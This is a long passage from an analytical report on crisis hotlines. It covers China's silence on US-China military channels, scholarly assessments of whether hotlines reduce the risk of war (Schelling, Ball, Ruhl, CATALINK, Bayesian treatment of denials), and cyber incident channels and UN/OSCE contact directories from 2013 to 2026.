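China has good reasons for its silence, though Americans often treat it as a failure to understand how crises work. The most important is that a hotline favors the United States, whose ships and aircraft patrol near China's coast far more than Chinese ones patrol near America's. A line that makes an accident less dangerous also makes those patrols less risky, so Washington may send more of them.

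Suppose, for illustration, that the United States flies 400 surveillance missions a year near China, that one in 1,000 ends in an accident, and that one accident in ten leads to an armed clash. There would be an accident about every two and a half years and a clash about every 25 years. If a hotline halved the chance that an accident led to a clash, there would be a clash about every 50 years.

| | Missions a year | Accidents a year | Average time between clashes |
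|---|---|---|---|
| No hotline | 400 | 0.4 | 25 years |
| Hotline, same number of missions | 400 | 0.4 | 50 years |
| Hotline, half as many missions again | 600 | 0.6 | 33 years |
| Hotline, twice as many missions | 800 | 0.8 | 25 years |

If the Americans double their flights, the hotline does not make a clash any less likely. If the increase is only 50 percent, clashes become rarer, but China has to put up with 50 percent more surveillance and accidents. Beijing can therefore object to a hotline without claiming that it makes war more likely, because any increase in flights can leave China worse off even when the risk of war falls.

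By the same reasoning, some danger may be useful to China, because American commanders may keep their distance if they know that nobody will help them out of trouble after a collision. Thomas Schelling, the early promoter of the Moscow line, also wrote about threats that work by leaving something to chance, and a telephone that might not be answered can be one. This argument is close to the Chinese suspicion of American motives that Fortune reported.

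Another reason is that a Chinese general who answers before the Party has decided may give a wrong account of what happened or concede something his leaders would have refused. This caution has some basis in other crises. In June 1967, for example, the Soviet ambassador accepted a ceasefire resolution that Kosygin apparently did not want. A government avoids such mistakes by waiting until it knows the facts and has agreed on its position.

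Governments can also leave a call unanswered to send a message. If Chinese leaders had taken an American call soon after the bombing in Belgrade, Washington could have apologized and begun treating the matter as closed. By not answering, they showed that an explanation would not be enough to close it. India may have avoided official contact with Pakistan in 2019 for a similar reason. China is unusual mainly in how often it uses silence this way.

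### The American reply

The US military has long argued for open lines to the PLA, at both senior and working levels, to keep incidents from escalating. In the American view, the patrols do not depend on a hotline, because Washington flies them to gather intelligence and regards them as lawful in international airspace. The EP-3 was already flying off Hainan in 2001, seven years before the defense telephone link opened. This is only weak evidence against the Chinese argument, because the presidential line and the consultative agreement already existed by then, and one flight cannot show whether a better line would have led to more flights.

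Americans can also point out that the risk of an accident, which China leaves in place, endangers Chinese pilots too. The threat of an accident is useful only until one happens. After that, each government needs to find out what the other intends, which is harder if no one answers the hotline.

The argument about authority is easier to answer, because a first reply need not commit anyone to anything. Moscow's holding reply to Nixon in December 1971 promised almost nothing, but it showed Washington that the message had arrived and that somebody was dealing with it. The Party could authorize a duty officer in advance to confirm the same two things, and to release a short list of approved facts immediately, such as the position of a damaged aircraft or the condition of its crew. The American and Russian risk reduction centers send their notices every day on this principle.

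China's dealings with its neighbors also suggest that Party control is not the whole explanation. Miller lists Chinese hotline agreements with South Korea, Vietnam, Taiwan and Japan, among others. The one with South Korea links navies and air forces as well as defense chiefs. Shortly before the Singapore conference of 2023, where Austin spoke only briefly with his Chinese counterpart at dinner, China signed a memorandum with Singapore that included a secure defense telephone link, according to the United States Institute of Peace, or USIP (2023). The Party controls the PLA in these relationships too, but the United States differs in its patrols, its support for Taiwan and its strong desire for the line. These other lines may turn out to be no more reliable, however, since an agreement does not guarantee that China will answer a call.

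Silence conveys little information. It can show displeasure, but it can also mean that leaders are divided or preparing to act. In October 1973 American officials wanted Moscow to worry, but they also sent a written reply within hours, so Soviet leaders knew what was expected of them. China could likewise refuse an apology while still answering the telephone.

The Pentagon said in its annual report on China, as quoted by BusinessWorld, that it was "unclear" how Chinese leaders view the usefulness of crisis communications. Some Americans also have doubts. Miller cites a 2020 discussion of the line to China in which Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution warned that hotlines can be used for propaganda and deception and may even make a crisis worse.

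The Chinese argument about surveillance is the strongest, because the United States operates near China and would gain more than China from making those operations safe. But this is a better reason to bargain over patrols than to refuse calls after an accident. By then the flight is over, and both countries share the only risk left to manage.

### Talks as a bargaining tool

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China responded by suspending several military channels, including the meetings held under the 1998 consultative agreement to prevent collisions. China was holding large exercises around Taiwan at the time, so the talks stopped just when its ships and aircraft were most likely to come close to American ones.

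The suspension was partial. If the two defense chiefs' meeting in May 2024 was their first in 18 months, they must have met around November 2022, three months after Pelosi's visit. Beijing had stopped working-level talks about safety but still let its minister meet the American secretary. If it had been too angry for any contact, or had wanted to keep its generals away from Americans, it would probably have canceled that meeting too.

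Beijing has mostly stopped and restarted contact according to the state of the political relationship. The consultative meetings resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, although nothing suggests that the sea and air around China had just become more dangerous. A year later, Chinese defense minister Dong Jun declined to meet US defense secretary Lloyd Austin, the first time in a year that the talks had broken down (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*).

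Beijing can bargain in this way because Washington wants the channels more than it does. American officials have asked for them repeatedly and in public. Admiral John Aquilino, then head of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, had a standing request to talk to General Lin Xiangyang, who commanded the Chinese forces facing Taiwan, but for a long time the two did not speak. Chinese leaders can infer from such requests that contact has bargaining value. Withholding it makes China somewhat less safe too, but they can expect a net gain if they think the United States worries more about accidents than they do.

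China is sometimes more willing to create a channel than to use one. An article in War on the Rocks notes that the two countries concluded their 2014 memorandums after a dispute over American charges against Chinese hackers. They set up the working group in 2020, amid quarrels over COVID-19 and the closure of China's consulate in Houston. The article recommends that Washington reset its expectations of how China will use crisis communications. Agreeing to a new channel shows that a government wants to calm a quarrel, which is useful even if nobody calls, but the number of agreements is a poor guide to whether China will answer.

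The two sides established the working group in 2020, but at talks in May 2024 US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin was still welcoming plans for a "crisis-communications working group" by the end of that year. DW's *US, China seek guardrails as Taiwan tensions persist* (2024) reports that Beijing called the talks "positive, practical and constructive."

The day after Xi met President Trump in South Korea in the autumn of 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dong in Malaysia. The two militaries already had several channels of communication, but Hegseth then announced that he and Dong had agreed "we should set up military-to-military channels" to defuse problems, according to SpaceWar.

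### The memorandum of 2026

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. Before the visit, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties when Xi visits* (2026) cited sources who said the two sides had been discussing ways to improve their military channels. After the visit, China announced that the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The leaders also agreed to create a channel for AI incidents.

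By early December 2026, neither government had announced a signing or published a text. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the one-page Chinese account of the summit as light on details. The agreed subject is public, but it is not known whether the memorandum would create a new line, change how the existing one works, or only restate principles.

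The working group met in Washington on November 2 and 3. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which draws on the American government's account, they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate "expediently and effectively." Those topics relate to the delays in Beijing, but a commitment to have an authorized officer acknowledge every call within a fixed time would address the delays more directly than another telephone would.

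China's defense ministry counted this as the group's fourth meeting, in a statement that Global Times published as *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). If the ministry was counting from 2020, the group has met four times in seven years, although the Americans call the meeting annual. Neither government mentioned a signing in its account.

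This time the delay may have come from the American side. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements within the Trump administration were slowing the negotiations. Profile did not say what the disagreements were about. The two sides were reportedly trying to finish before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

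Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but the Chinese account of the meeting, China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the memorandum. Meanwhile, the older arrangements were working. Officers from both countries met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 under the 1998 consultative agreement, reviewed how well their ships and aircraft had followed the encounter rules that year, and discussed topics for their 2027 meeting, according to China Military's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

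## What scholars have concluded about whether hotlines reduce the risk of war

Scholars have not been able to show that hotlines reduce the risk of war. Most still think hotlines are worth having, because they cost little and might help prevent an enormous disaster. They base this judgment on reasoning about what enemies need to tell each other, a handful of real crises and a few simulated ones.

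### Talking during a war

Thomas Schelling began writing about communication between enemies before any hotline existed, so he argued from logic. He thought that two enemies who cannot talk may still limit a war, but only by settling on a limit that both would think of on their own, such as a border or a ban on nuclear weapons. If they have already crossed the obvious limits and each has used a few nuclear weapons, both may be willing to stop if the other does, but no particular number of explosions stands out as the place to stop. With a working hotline, one leader could propose that both stop at noon.

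This is why Schelling wrote in 1966, in a passage Miller quotes, that probably no measure was "more critical to the process of arms control" than making sure enemies could still communicate if war broke out.

Schelling did not think more communication always made people safer. He pointed out that good communications can put the target of a threat at a disadvantage, because a threat works only if the target receives it. He also warned about the effects of haste. In 1984 he complained that the hotline had led to few further preparations for calming a crisis. The risk reduction centers, agreed on three years later, partly addressed that complaint.

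### Whether the line would survive

Schelling's argument requires equipment that still works after nuclear weapons have exploded. In *Improving Communications Links between Moscow and Washington* (1991), the Australian defense scholar Desmond Ball concluded that the hotline's facilities could not be relied on to control or end a nuclear war. A Harvard group had written in 1983 that the line might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange."

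The hotline's terminals are in or near two capitals that would be among the first targets, so an attack could destroy the terminals even if neither side wanted to cut the line. Anti-satellite weapons could disable the satellites. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can damage electronics and power supplies over a wide area. The operators might also be dead or unable to reach their posts.

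Ball proposed two satellites reserved for the hotline, with both mobile and fixed ground stations so that an attacker could not destroy every station by hitting known sites. Optical fiber would carry messages on the ground. A high-frequency radio circuit would be a backup, since its signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and do not need satellites or undersea cables.

The two governments have replaced much of the equipment since Ball wrote, and they keep the technical details secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much sturdier the line has become. If Ball's conclusion still holds, the line would probably fail before most of the deaths occurred.

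Christian Ruhl's 2023 report for Founders Pledge, *Call me, maybe*, estimates what a sturdier line might be worth. Ruhl assumes a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year. A limited war would kill 1 million people and an all-out war 1 billion, and one war in five would become all-out. If a line that survived reduced that last chance from 20 percent to 19.98 percent, the expected saving would be

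0.01 × 0.0002 × 999 million ≈ 2,000 lives a year.

Ruhl chose the numbers for illustration, so the estimate shows why even a tiny improvement could justify a large expense, but not that the improvement would happen. A line that raised the chance of all-out war by the same amount would cause an expected 2,000 deaths a year, and Ruhl is uncertain whether hotlines reduce the risk of escalation or increase it. They could increase it because leaders who doubt that they could communicate during a nuclear war may be more reluctant to risk one.

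#### CATALINK

The best-known proposal for a line that could survive is CATALINK. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), a workshop report written with two other organizations, described a system with as few components as possible to supplement existing hotlines.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes a communication system that would link the leaders of every nuclear-armed state. A leader would send messages from the Puck, a simple and secure device. The Broker would connect the Puck to a worldwide mesh network that would run all the time. Each station in the network would pass on messages for the others, so a message could travel around damaged stations.

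A hotline linking many states could matter even to governments that are not fighting. Ruhl imagines a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that disables satellites and cuts communication between Washington, Moscow and Beijing. None of the three wants to join the war, but each needs to know what the others are doing.

According to Taylor and Bean, the developers hope to use open-source technology. Experts in every country could then inspect the design, and no government would have to share a secret cipher. The Norwegian cipher machine also let governments avoid sharing secret ciphers in 1963.

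In March 2026 the institute still called CATALINK a "blueprint." The Swiss and German foreign ministries were supporting the work, but neither country has nuclear weapons, and the institute named no nuclear-armed government that had agreed to use the system. The institute still listed CATALINK among its projects that September. Progress could be slow even with a finished design. Ruhl counts three major upgrades to the Moscow–Washington line in 59 years, which implies about a 5 percent chance of one in any year.

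A surviving link would be useful only if leaders also survived and still controlled their forces. A president who agreed over CATALINK to stop firing would have to send the order to submarines and missile crews over military networks that nuclear explosions might have damaged.

### Why a denial proves so little

Even a hotline that works perfectly can carry messages that a dishonest government could send as easily as an honest one. In a crisis, the most common example is a denial.

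Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system reports an attack, and that such a warning has a 5 percent chance of being real. The threatened leader asks the rival government whether it has attacked. An innocent rival denies it 99 percent of the time, and a guilty one denies it 95 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance of an attack after a denial:

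P(attack | denial) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.0475 / 0.988 ≈ 4.8 percent.

The denial has lowered the chance by only about a fifth of a percentage point. Now suppose that the denial comes with evidence that an innocent rival could still supply 99 percent of the time, but a guilty one only 10 percent of the time:

P(attack | denial with evidence) = (0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.005 / 0.9455 ≈ 0.5 percent.

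Out of 10,000 such warnings, 500 would be real attacks and 9,500 would be false alarms.

| What the rival sends | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare denial | 475 | 9,405 | 4.8% |
| A denial with evidence | 50 | 9,405 | 0.5% |
| No denial | 25 | 95 | 20.8% |

The first and third rows describe the same situation, in which the rival either denies the attack or does not. A denial is barely reassuring because everyone expects one, but the lack of one is alarming. This holds only if innocent governments nearly always answer. When a government often ignores calls for political reasons, as China has done, its silence is much weaker evidence of an attack.

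A faster line would deliver the bare denial sooner, but the chance of an attack would still be 4.8 percent. If the leader can wait ten minutes, good evidence at the end of that time is better than a bare denial at once. A faster line helps when it delivers the evidence before the leader has to decide.

Evidence is useful when the recipient can check it independently, such as the position of a ship that the recipient's own submarines are following. According to Simon and Simon, Kosygin told the Egyptian ambassador in June 1967 that he rejected Egypt's charge against the American carriers because Soviet intelligence had seen nothing unusual and Johnson had personally ruled it out. Only the intelligence was a check on the facts, and the record does not show how much weight Kosygin gave each reason.

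Governments may find it hard to supply such evidence because it can reveal a submarine's position or the quality of their radars. Even if secrecy kept innocent rivals from supplying it half the time, the evidence would lower the chance of an attack to about 1 percent when it arrived.

Messages are still useful when there is no penalty for sending a false one, as long as neither side gains by lying. This was true of the deconfliction line that the United States and Russia used for Syria, because both air forces wanted to avoid collisions.

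### Whether the hotline itself creates trust

Simon and Simon's theory of temporary trust could explain why a leader might believe a hotline message but doubt the same message from an embassy. They attribute the effect to a shared understanding from the Cuban missile crisis that neither side wants nuclear war. It occurs only if both leaders regard the situation as a crisis, their messages stay private and pass only between the two of them, and they don't trust each other enough to manage without the line.

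If this is right, lying on the hotline carries some risk, because a leader who is caught may damage a channel he will need later.

The evidence comes from the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Simon and Simon searched government records and memoirs for signs of trust, such as sharing information or asking for help, and for signs of distrust, such as threats. They chose these two crises because both ended in cooperation. This is a reasonable way to look for a possible cause, but it cannot show how often hotlines succeed, because it leaves out the failures. They also had few Soviet sources, and they do not claim that trust alone ended either crisis.

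Simon and Simon also acknowledge that trusting someone and acting as if one did have "indistinguishable" consequences for behavior, which makes trust hard to identify. Their own interpretation of Kosygin's first message of June 5, 1967, changed. In 2017 they suspected it was meant to buy time for the Arab armies, but in 2020 they read it as an invitation to trust.

In their 2024 study of the Carter years, Simon and Simon separately coded the emotions in each message and then compared results. Carter broke at least one of the hotline's customs every time he used it. Brezhnev seldom complained openly but began doing the same. By the time of the Afghan invasion, neither leader was pretending to follow the line's customary tone. Simon and Simon conclude that a hotline may recover from this kind of damage once the offending leader leaves office. The line's reputation evidently did not keep the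 two men's exchanges friendly as relations between their countries worsened.

### Whether having a line is reassuring

Schelling thought the 1963 link was reassuring even when nobody used it, and the same may be true of other hotlines. Miller calls the hotline an insurance policy worth having and notes that Washington and Moscow have kept theirs running through every change in their relations.

The opposing view is that governments open and use hotlines when relations are already good enough. The 2015 line between the United States and India is an extreme case. An adviser to President Obama described it as "a secure line between two very close partners," not one for crises. Miller thinks it could still help Washington mediate between India and Pakistan, and would be more useful if Washington had a similar line to Pakistan.

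The two Koreas provide the clearest evidence that politics can decide whether a hotline works. They opened their first in September 1971 so that their Red Cross societies could negotiate, and eventually built more than 40. Most run through the border village of Panmunjom. Some carry daily calls, while others are for negotiations, air and sea traffic, or the two militaries. North Korea cut the lines at least eight times between 1976 and 2021.

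| North Korea cut the lines | Occasion | Lines restored |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | It renounced the 1953 armistice during a period of high tension | Summer 2013 |
| February 2016 | South Korea suspended work at a joint industrial zone after a northern nuclear test | January 2018 |
| August 2021 | American and South Korean forces held joint exercises | October 2021 |

The lines between North and South Korea were cut when relations were bad and restored when North Korea wanted to talk, as it did in January 2018 about the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The two leaders got a direct line that April, a week before a friendly summit. The cut of August 2021 is especially significant because it came over a military exercise, the sort of activity that one side may need to explain to the other.

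North Korea's cuts to the hotlines also had some value as signals. The two sides called each other so regularly that South Korea knew the line had been cut in March 2013 as soon as nobody answered its 9 a.m. call. But cutting a line signaled only that North Korea was angry, which its public statements usually made clear anyway. North Korea kept reconnecting the lines, which suggests it found them useful.

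Whether to use a working line is a political decision too. When North Korea challenged the sea boundary in December 1973, American officials held a "lengthy discussion" before they recommended opening the line between Seoul and Pyongyang, according to the minutes that Miller cites.

### Judging from a few cases

Miller's 2020 survey draws on hotline agreements, declassified messages and memoirs from several countries. He concludes that a hotline only carries messages, and can calm or inflame a crisis depending on what leaders send. His conclusion fits the record well, but it also means that the average effect of hotlines is very hard to estimate.

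Scholars disagree even about the best-documented crisis. Ball thought the exchange of June 10, 1967, may have prevented a confrontation between the superpowers, while Miller thinks the hotline made the crisis worse at one critical moment. Both can cite the same messages, because Kosygin's threat was alarming but the later replies were calming.

Studying more cases provides only limited further evidence. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, says the US-Soviet hotline was used about 18 times during the Cold War and credits it with helping to keep wars in South Asia and Lebanon from spreading. The known messages do not show that it was decisive in either place. The uses are also not independent tests, because they involved the same two governments and often the same leaders.

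Some cases have weak sources, including one that would be an ideal example of a hotline preventing a misunderstanding. Ball reported that in December 1984 Moscow used the hotline to warn Washington about a stray missile that seemed to be heading for Hamburg but crashed in Finland. Ruhl found that Ball had apparently relied on a British tabloid.

Ruhl counted messages instead of crises, and classed about 86 percent of those sent in June 1967 as crisis management, 5 percent as threats and 10 percent as mixed or unclear. These figures describe what the leaders wrote and don't measure what their messages achieved. A count also gives a threat of war the same weight as a routine update on a ceasefire.

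The most dangerous pairs of rivals already have hotlines, so Ruhl recommends finding out why China leaves calls unanswered before paying for new lines. Ruhl also recommends better research, starting with experiments.

### Experiments and war games

Ruhl proposes an experiment in which researchers would put teams through the same simulated nuclear crisis and randomly choose which teams had a working communication channel. If they ran it often enough, the difference in outcomes would show the channel's effect, at least among people playing a game. Ruhl knew of no study that had done this. A single game with 100 to 200 participants might cost $25,000 to $50,000.

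Two exercises in February 2026 resembled real crises more closely than laboratory experiments can, but neither made this comparison. In Geneva, the Institute for Security and Technology had diplomats, policy experts and technologists play out a crisis among four fictional nuclear powers. First, damage to undersea cables cut internet and secure military communications, and then other systems failed. The players increasingly could not tell deliberate deception from technical breakdown. They tried communicating through social media and public speeches, but had trouble knowing what to believe. Intermediaries were better at proving who had sent a message, but they could be too slow.

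The institute concluded that a lack of reliable communications could speed up escalation. That is plausible, but the institute promotes CATALINK and had built the failures into the scenario, so the exercise could not show that a better line would have changed the outcome. One of its speakers, the former Pentagon official David Helvey, pointed out that even a very resilient military line fails if one side hesitates to respond.

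*Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach* (Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in Bahrain in which Indian and Pakistani participants played out two crises between fictional countries modeled on their own. It reports that each side saw its own moves as limited and defensive and the other's as hostile, and that messages between the teams did little to correct this. The organizers prevented outside powers from stepping in, which frustrated players who had hoped the United States or China would help them.

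The second game nevertheless ended in a ceasefire. As the players came closer to using nuclear weapons, they began to fear losing control of the crisis more than they feared each other. Wheeler and colleagues think this shared fear helped stop the escalation. It is hard to know from only two games whether this would happen again. Some participants also objected to a scenario that began with one country attacking the other.

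Wheeler and colleagues recommend new lines between the two countries' leaders and national security advisers, and regular use of them in quiet times. They also want officials to practice writing messages that explain why a move is defensive and acknowledge how it may look to the other side. The other side has little reason to believe such an explanation unless it can check part of it. But the explanation is more useful than a bare denial, because a frightened government learns what to look for.

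## Channels for cyber incidents, 2013 to 2026

Since 2013, governments have extended some of the older channels to cyber incidents and set up directories of officials whom other governments can call. They have done this even though a government may not know for months who broke into a computer network, and may have nothing to check that is comparable to the radar data it can soon use to check notice of a missile launch.

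### Why cyber incidents are harder to discuss

Radar shows where a missile came from, but the source of a network intrusion is harder to identify because intruders can work through computers in several countries, reuse another group's code or leave traces in a foreign language. Pleil (2025) notes in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* that governments sometimes hire outsiders for such operations so that they can deny involvement. Establishing who was responsible, which specialists call attribution, is often slow, and a government that succeeds may keep its finding secret for political reasons.

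Until the work of tracing a cyberattack is fairly advanced, a government may not know whom to call. If it calls the wrong country, it accuses an innocent government. Even if it calls the right one, officials there may unknowingly give a false answer, since leaders do not always know what criminals on their territory, or their own intelligence services, are doing.

An intruder's intentions are also hard to judge. Someone inside a power company's network may be there to copy documents or to prepare to switch off equipment later, and the early signs of both look much the same. Pleil warns that leaders may misjudge such an intrusion and escalate a conflict by accident, but notes that operations in which one attacker posed as another have not yet led to accidental escalation.

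Private firms and their customers often know about an incident before senior officials do. When Russian hackers broke into the network of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the DNC removed them with help from the security firm CrowdStrike and took the story to the Washington Post, which published it on June 14, 2016. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, the national security adviser, Susan Rice, and the White House cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, learned of the break-in from the press. The FBI had been warning the DNC's staff since 2015, but the officials who might have contacted Moscow did not know about the break-in.

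Even then, most officials thought the break-in was ordinary spying, so they had little reason to contact Moscow. Hardly anyone had considered that the hackers might publish what they stole.

### The US–Russian arrangement of 2013

Presidents Obama and Putin announced their countries' cyber channels on June 17, 2013, at a summit in Northern Ireland. As PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) explains, Americans called the subject cybersecurity, meaning the protection of computers and data, while Russians called it international information security, which also covers what people publish online. As a compromise, the two governments referred to threats "to or in the use of" information and communications technologies.

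The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes the three channels. The most senior was a secure voice line between the White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, for managing a crisis that had already begun. The two governments planned to build it into the existing leaders' hotline system. Speech made more sense here than on the 1963 link because two specialists might need to question each other about technical details.

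The governments also agreed to send messages about cyber incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which were already staffed around the clock. Unlike missile notices, these messages would be "formal inquiries" about incidents "of national concern," so someone would have to decide each time whether an incident qualified.

The third channel connected the two countries' computer emergency response teams, the technical units that help organizations deal with attacks. Each team was to regularly share information with the other about malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory. This avoided much of the attribution problem, because an engineer can report that an attack came through a Russian server without saying that the Russian government was behind it.

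A joint working group met in Washington in November 2013 and planned to meet in Russia the following year. The second meeting never took place, because the Obama administration froze the group's parent commission over the conflict in Ukraine.

### The warning of October 2016

On October 31, 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the United States sent Russia a warning through the risk reduction centers. The Independent reported that, according to officials, the administration had never used the centers' cyber line before. The warning was sent as an e-mail between the two centers, not over the leaders' hotline, though some reporters called the line the "Red Phone."

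Obama had already warned Putin in person at a summit in China in September. On October 7, Rice gave the Russian ambassador a written warning from Obama to Putin. The same day, American officials publicly blamed the Russian government for stealing e-mails from political organizations. They also said that someone had been scanning state election systems, mostly from servers run by a Russian company, but that they could not yet attribute this to the Russian government.

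The October 31 message referred to the public statement and the scanning. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its account with part of the text blacked out. According to NBC Philadelphia, a senior official told NBC News that one passage read, "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace," and that Washington would hold Russia to those standards.

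The committee counted eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, but only three had any substance. After the warning, the Americans sent technical information about the malicious activity. Moscow denied any connection with it and said Russia had been a victim of some of it too.

The technical information gave Russian specialists more to investigate than a bare accusation would have. But sending it could reveal to the hackers how much the Americans had detected. Moscow's denial proved little because it came without evidence.

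Rice did not consider using the line an escalation. Russian officials had often complained that Washington was not using official channels, which Washington addressed by sending this message. James Stavridis, a retired admiral who had commanded NATO's forces, called it "a dramatic step." They could disagree partly because nobody had used the channel before, so the Russians had no ordinary cyber messages to compare this one with. Officers who receive missile notices every week, by contrast, know what a normal one looks like.

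#### Whether the warnings deterred anything

Obama thought his September warning had partly worked. "We did not see further tampering of the election process," he said that December, according to IBTimes UK's *Obama says he warned Putin to 'cut it out' over US election*, though he noted that the leaks had already happened. Avril Haines, then a deputy national security adviser, also believed the warning had deterred Russia from manipulating the vote itself.

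The Senate Intelligence Committee was less sure and found that the high-level warnings "may or may not have tempered" what Russia did. Later investigations uncovered activity that the administration had missed. In October, Russian military intelligence officers were still looking for weaknesses in county websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida. Days before the election, they sent more than 100 e-mails carrying malicious software to election officials and organizations in Florida.

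The warnings therefore did not stop Russia from probing election systems. They may have persuaded Russia not to go further, but the public evidence does not settle whether it had planned to.

The message of October 31 is even harder to assess because the officials who claimed success were mainly judging Obama's conversation with Putin almost two months earlier. Rice told the committee that Washington considered its warning delivered at that meeting. The later message put the warning on record in a channel both governments had agreed to use, but there is no good evidence that it changed Russian behavior.

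### The brief revival of 2021

Presidents Putin and Trump discussed a joint cybersecurity unit in July 2017, but Trump dropped the idea within days, after members of Congress objected. Cooperation resumed only in 2021, after criminals locked the files of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and demanded payment to restore them. American authorities traced this ransomware attack to Russia, and officials from the White House and Russia's Security Council began regular consultations.

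The two countries revived the link between their emergency teams and resumed sharing evidence under a 1999 treaty on criminal matters. In January 2022 Russian police arrested several members of REvil, a ransomware gang, and Russia's security service said it had acted on an American request. No result this concrete is known to have come from the 2016 exchange. The problem was also easier, because Moscow could arrest private criminals without admitting that the Russian state had done anything wrong.

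The consultations ended soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In Newsweek's *Interview by Acting Director of the Department of International Information Security* (2022), the Russian diplomat Artur Lyukmanov said that Washington had unilaterally closed the expert group in March. He also said that Russia had regularly answered American requests, while American agencies had not done the same. Putin had made a similar complaint in 2021. Too few of the requests are public to check this complaint.

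In 2020, Putin also proposed an agreement on cyber incidents modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. PIR Center found no sign that the two governments ever seriously considered it. The comparison is awkward because naval captains usually know which country's ship they are facing, while a network's defenders often do not know whose hackers are attacking them.

There is no public evidence from 2025 or 2026 that the voice line or the link between the emergency teams is in use. The risk reduction centers still exchange missile notices, so either government could send a cyber inquiry the same way. The American center has handled a few cyber messages, though these may not have involved Moscow.

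### The United States and China

In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks to help its companies, or knowingly support others who did. They also agreed to hold regular high-level talks on cybercrime and to set up a hotline for officials to use when problems arose with a request for help with an investigation. The hotline was therefore meant more for resolving problems in police cooperation than for preventing war.

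In 2017 the Trump administration replaced these talks with a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met that October and then lapsed as relations worsened. By the end of 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the 2015 promise. No public account describes a serious incident that the two governments resolved over the hotline.

Part of the difficulty was that the United States and China had set up the channel to handle requests for help in catching criminals. Such requests work when both governments want the person caught. But if American investigators think the hacker works for the Chinese state, the request amounts to an accusation, and Chinese officials have little reason to answer it quickly.

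### Directories of people to call

Both arrangements depended on relations between two rivals. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), by contrast, is a security forum of 57 countries, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. In 2013 its members agreed to name officials whom the others could contact about cyber incidents. These are usually technical staff from emergency teams and policy staff from foreign ministries, so that an engineer can ask about malicious software and a diplomat can ask what a government intended.

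The United Nations opened a similar directory on May 9, 2024, after its members agreed in 2022 to create one, according to Dominioni (2026) in *Confidence-building measures*.

| | OSCE | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a contact | About 60 percent in 2015, all but one by 2022 | 92 in May 2024, about 120 by mid-2025 |
| Communication tests | Twice a year, begun in 2016 | Twice a year, begun in June 2024 |
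| Time to respond | 24 hours to confirm contact details, 48 for a simulated incident | 24 or 48 hours (sources differ) |
| Result | Good response overall, no public figure | 60 to 70 percent replied in 2024 |

The UN had about 300 contacts by mid-2025. Dominioni says its first test allowed 24 hours, while Pleil gives 48 hours for the tests in general.

If 120 of the UN's 193 members are in the directory and each has a 65 percent chance of answering, a member trying to reach another country at random would succeed about 40 percent of the time:

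(119 / 192) × 0.65 ≈ 0.40.

This is only a rough guide, because the response rate comes from 2024, when fewer countries had joined. Countries with large cyber agencies may also answer more reliably than average. Still, the test only asked officials to confirm that they had received an e-mail. In a real incident, they would have to find out what had happened and get permission to discuss it.

A caller uses the UN directory to find the right official, describes the incident and agrees with the official on a channel, which may be encrypted. The directory does not carry messages itself. An official who cannot answer at once should promise to look into the matter and say how long that may take. In March 2025 officials practiced using the directory in a simulation involving different time zones.

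#### What the directories have been used for

OSCE members have reported several real uses. Kazakhstan asked another country for information during an incident, and the Czech Republic warned others about malicious activity against hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Germany has shared information about major incidents since May 2022, including a 2023 attack on a company that runs computer systems for local governments. These exchanges did not require one government to accuse another, and none of them shows that a call prevented a confrontation between rivals.

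Members have also had longer to get used to the OSCE network. Its contacts meet every year, and members can send threat reports over a separate network linking their capitals. They compiled a glossary of more than 2,000 national cyber terms but gave up on agreeing common definitions.

Governments disagree about how important the UN directory should be. Russia promoted the idea, and in July 2026 its delegation pressed for improvements at the first full session of the UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). In the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), the European Union called the directory useful when governments have no other contact. In its *Australian Statement on Confidence Building Measures* (2026), Australia's UN mission warned against "overwhelming national points of contact" and wanted governments to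 remain free to use other channels.

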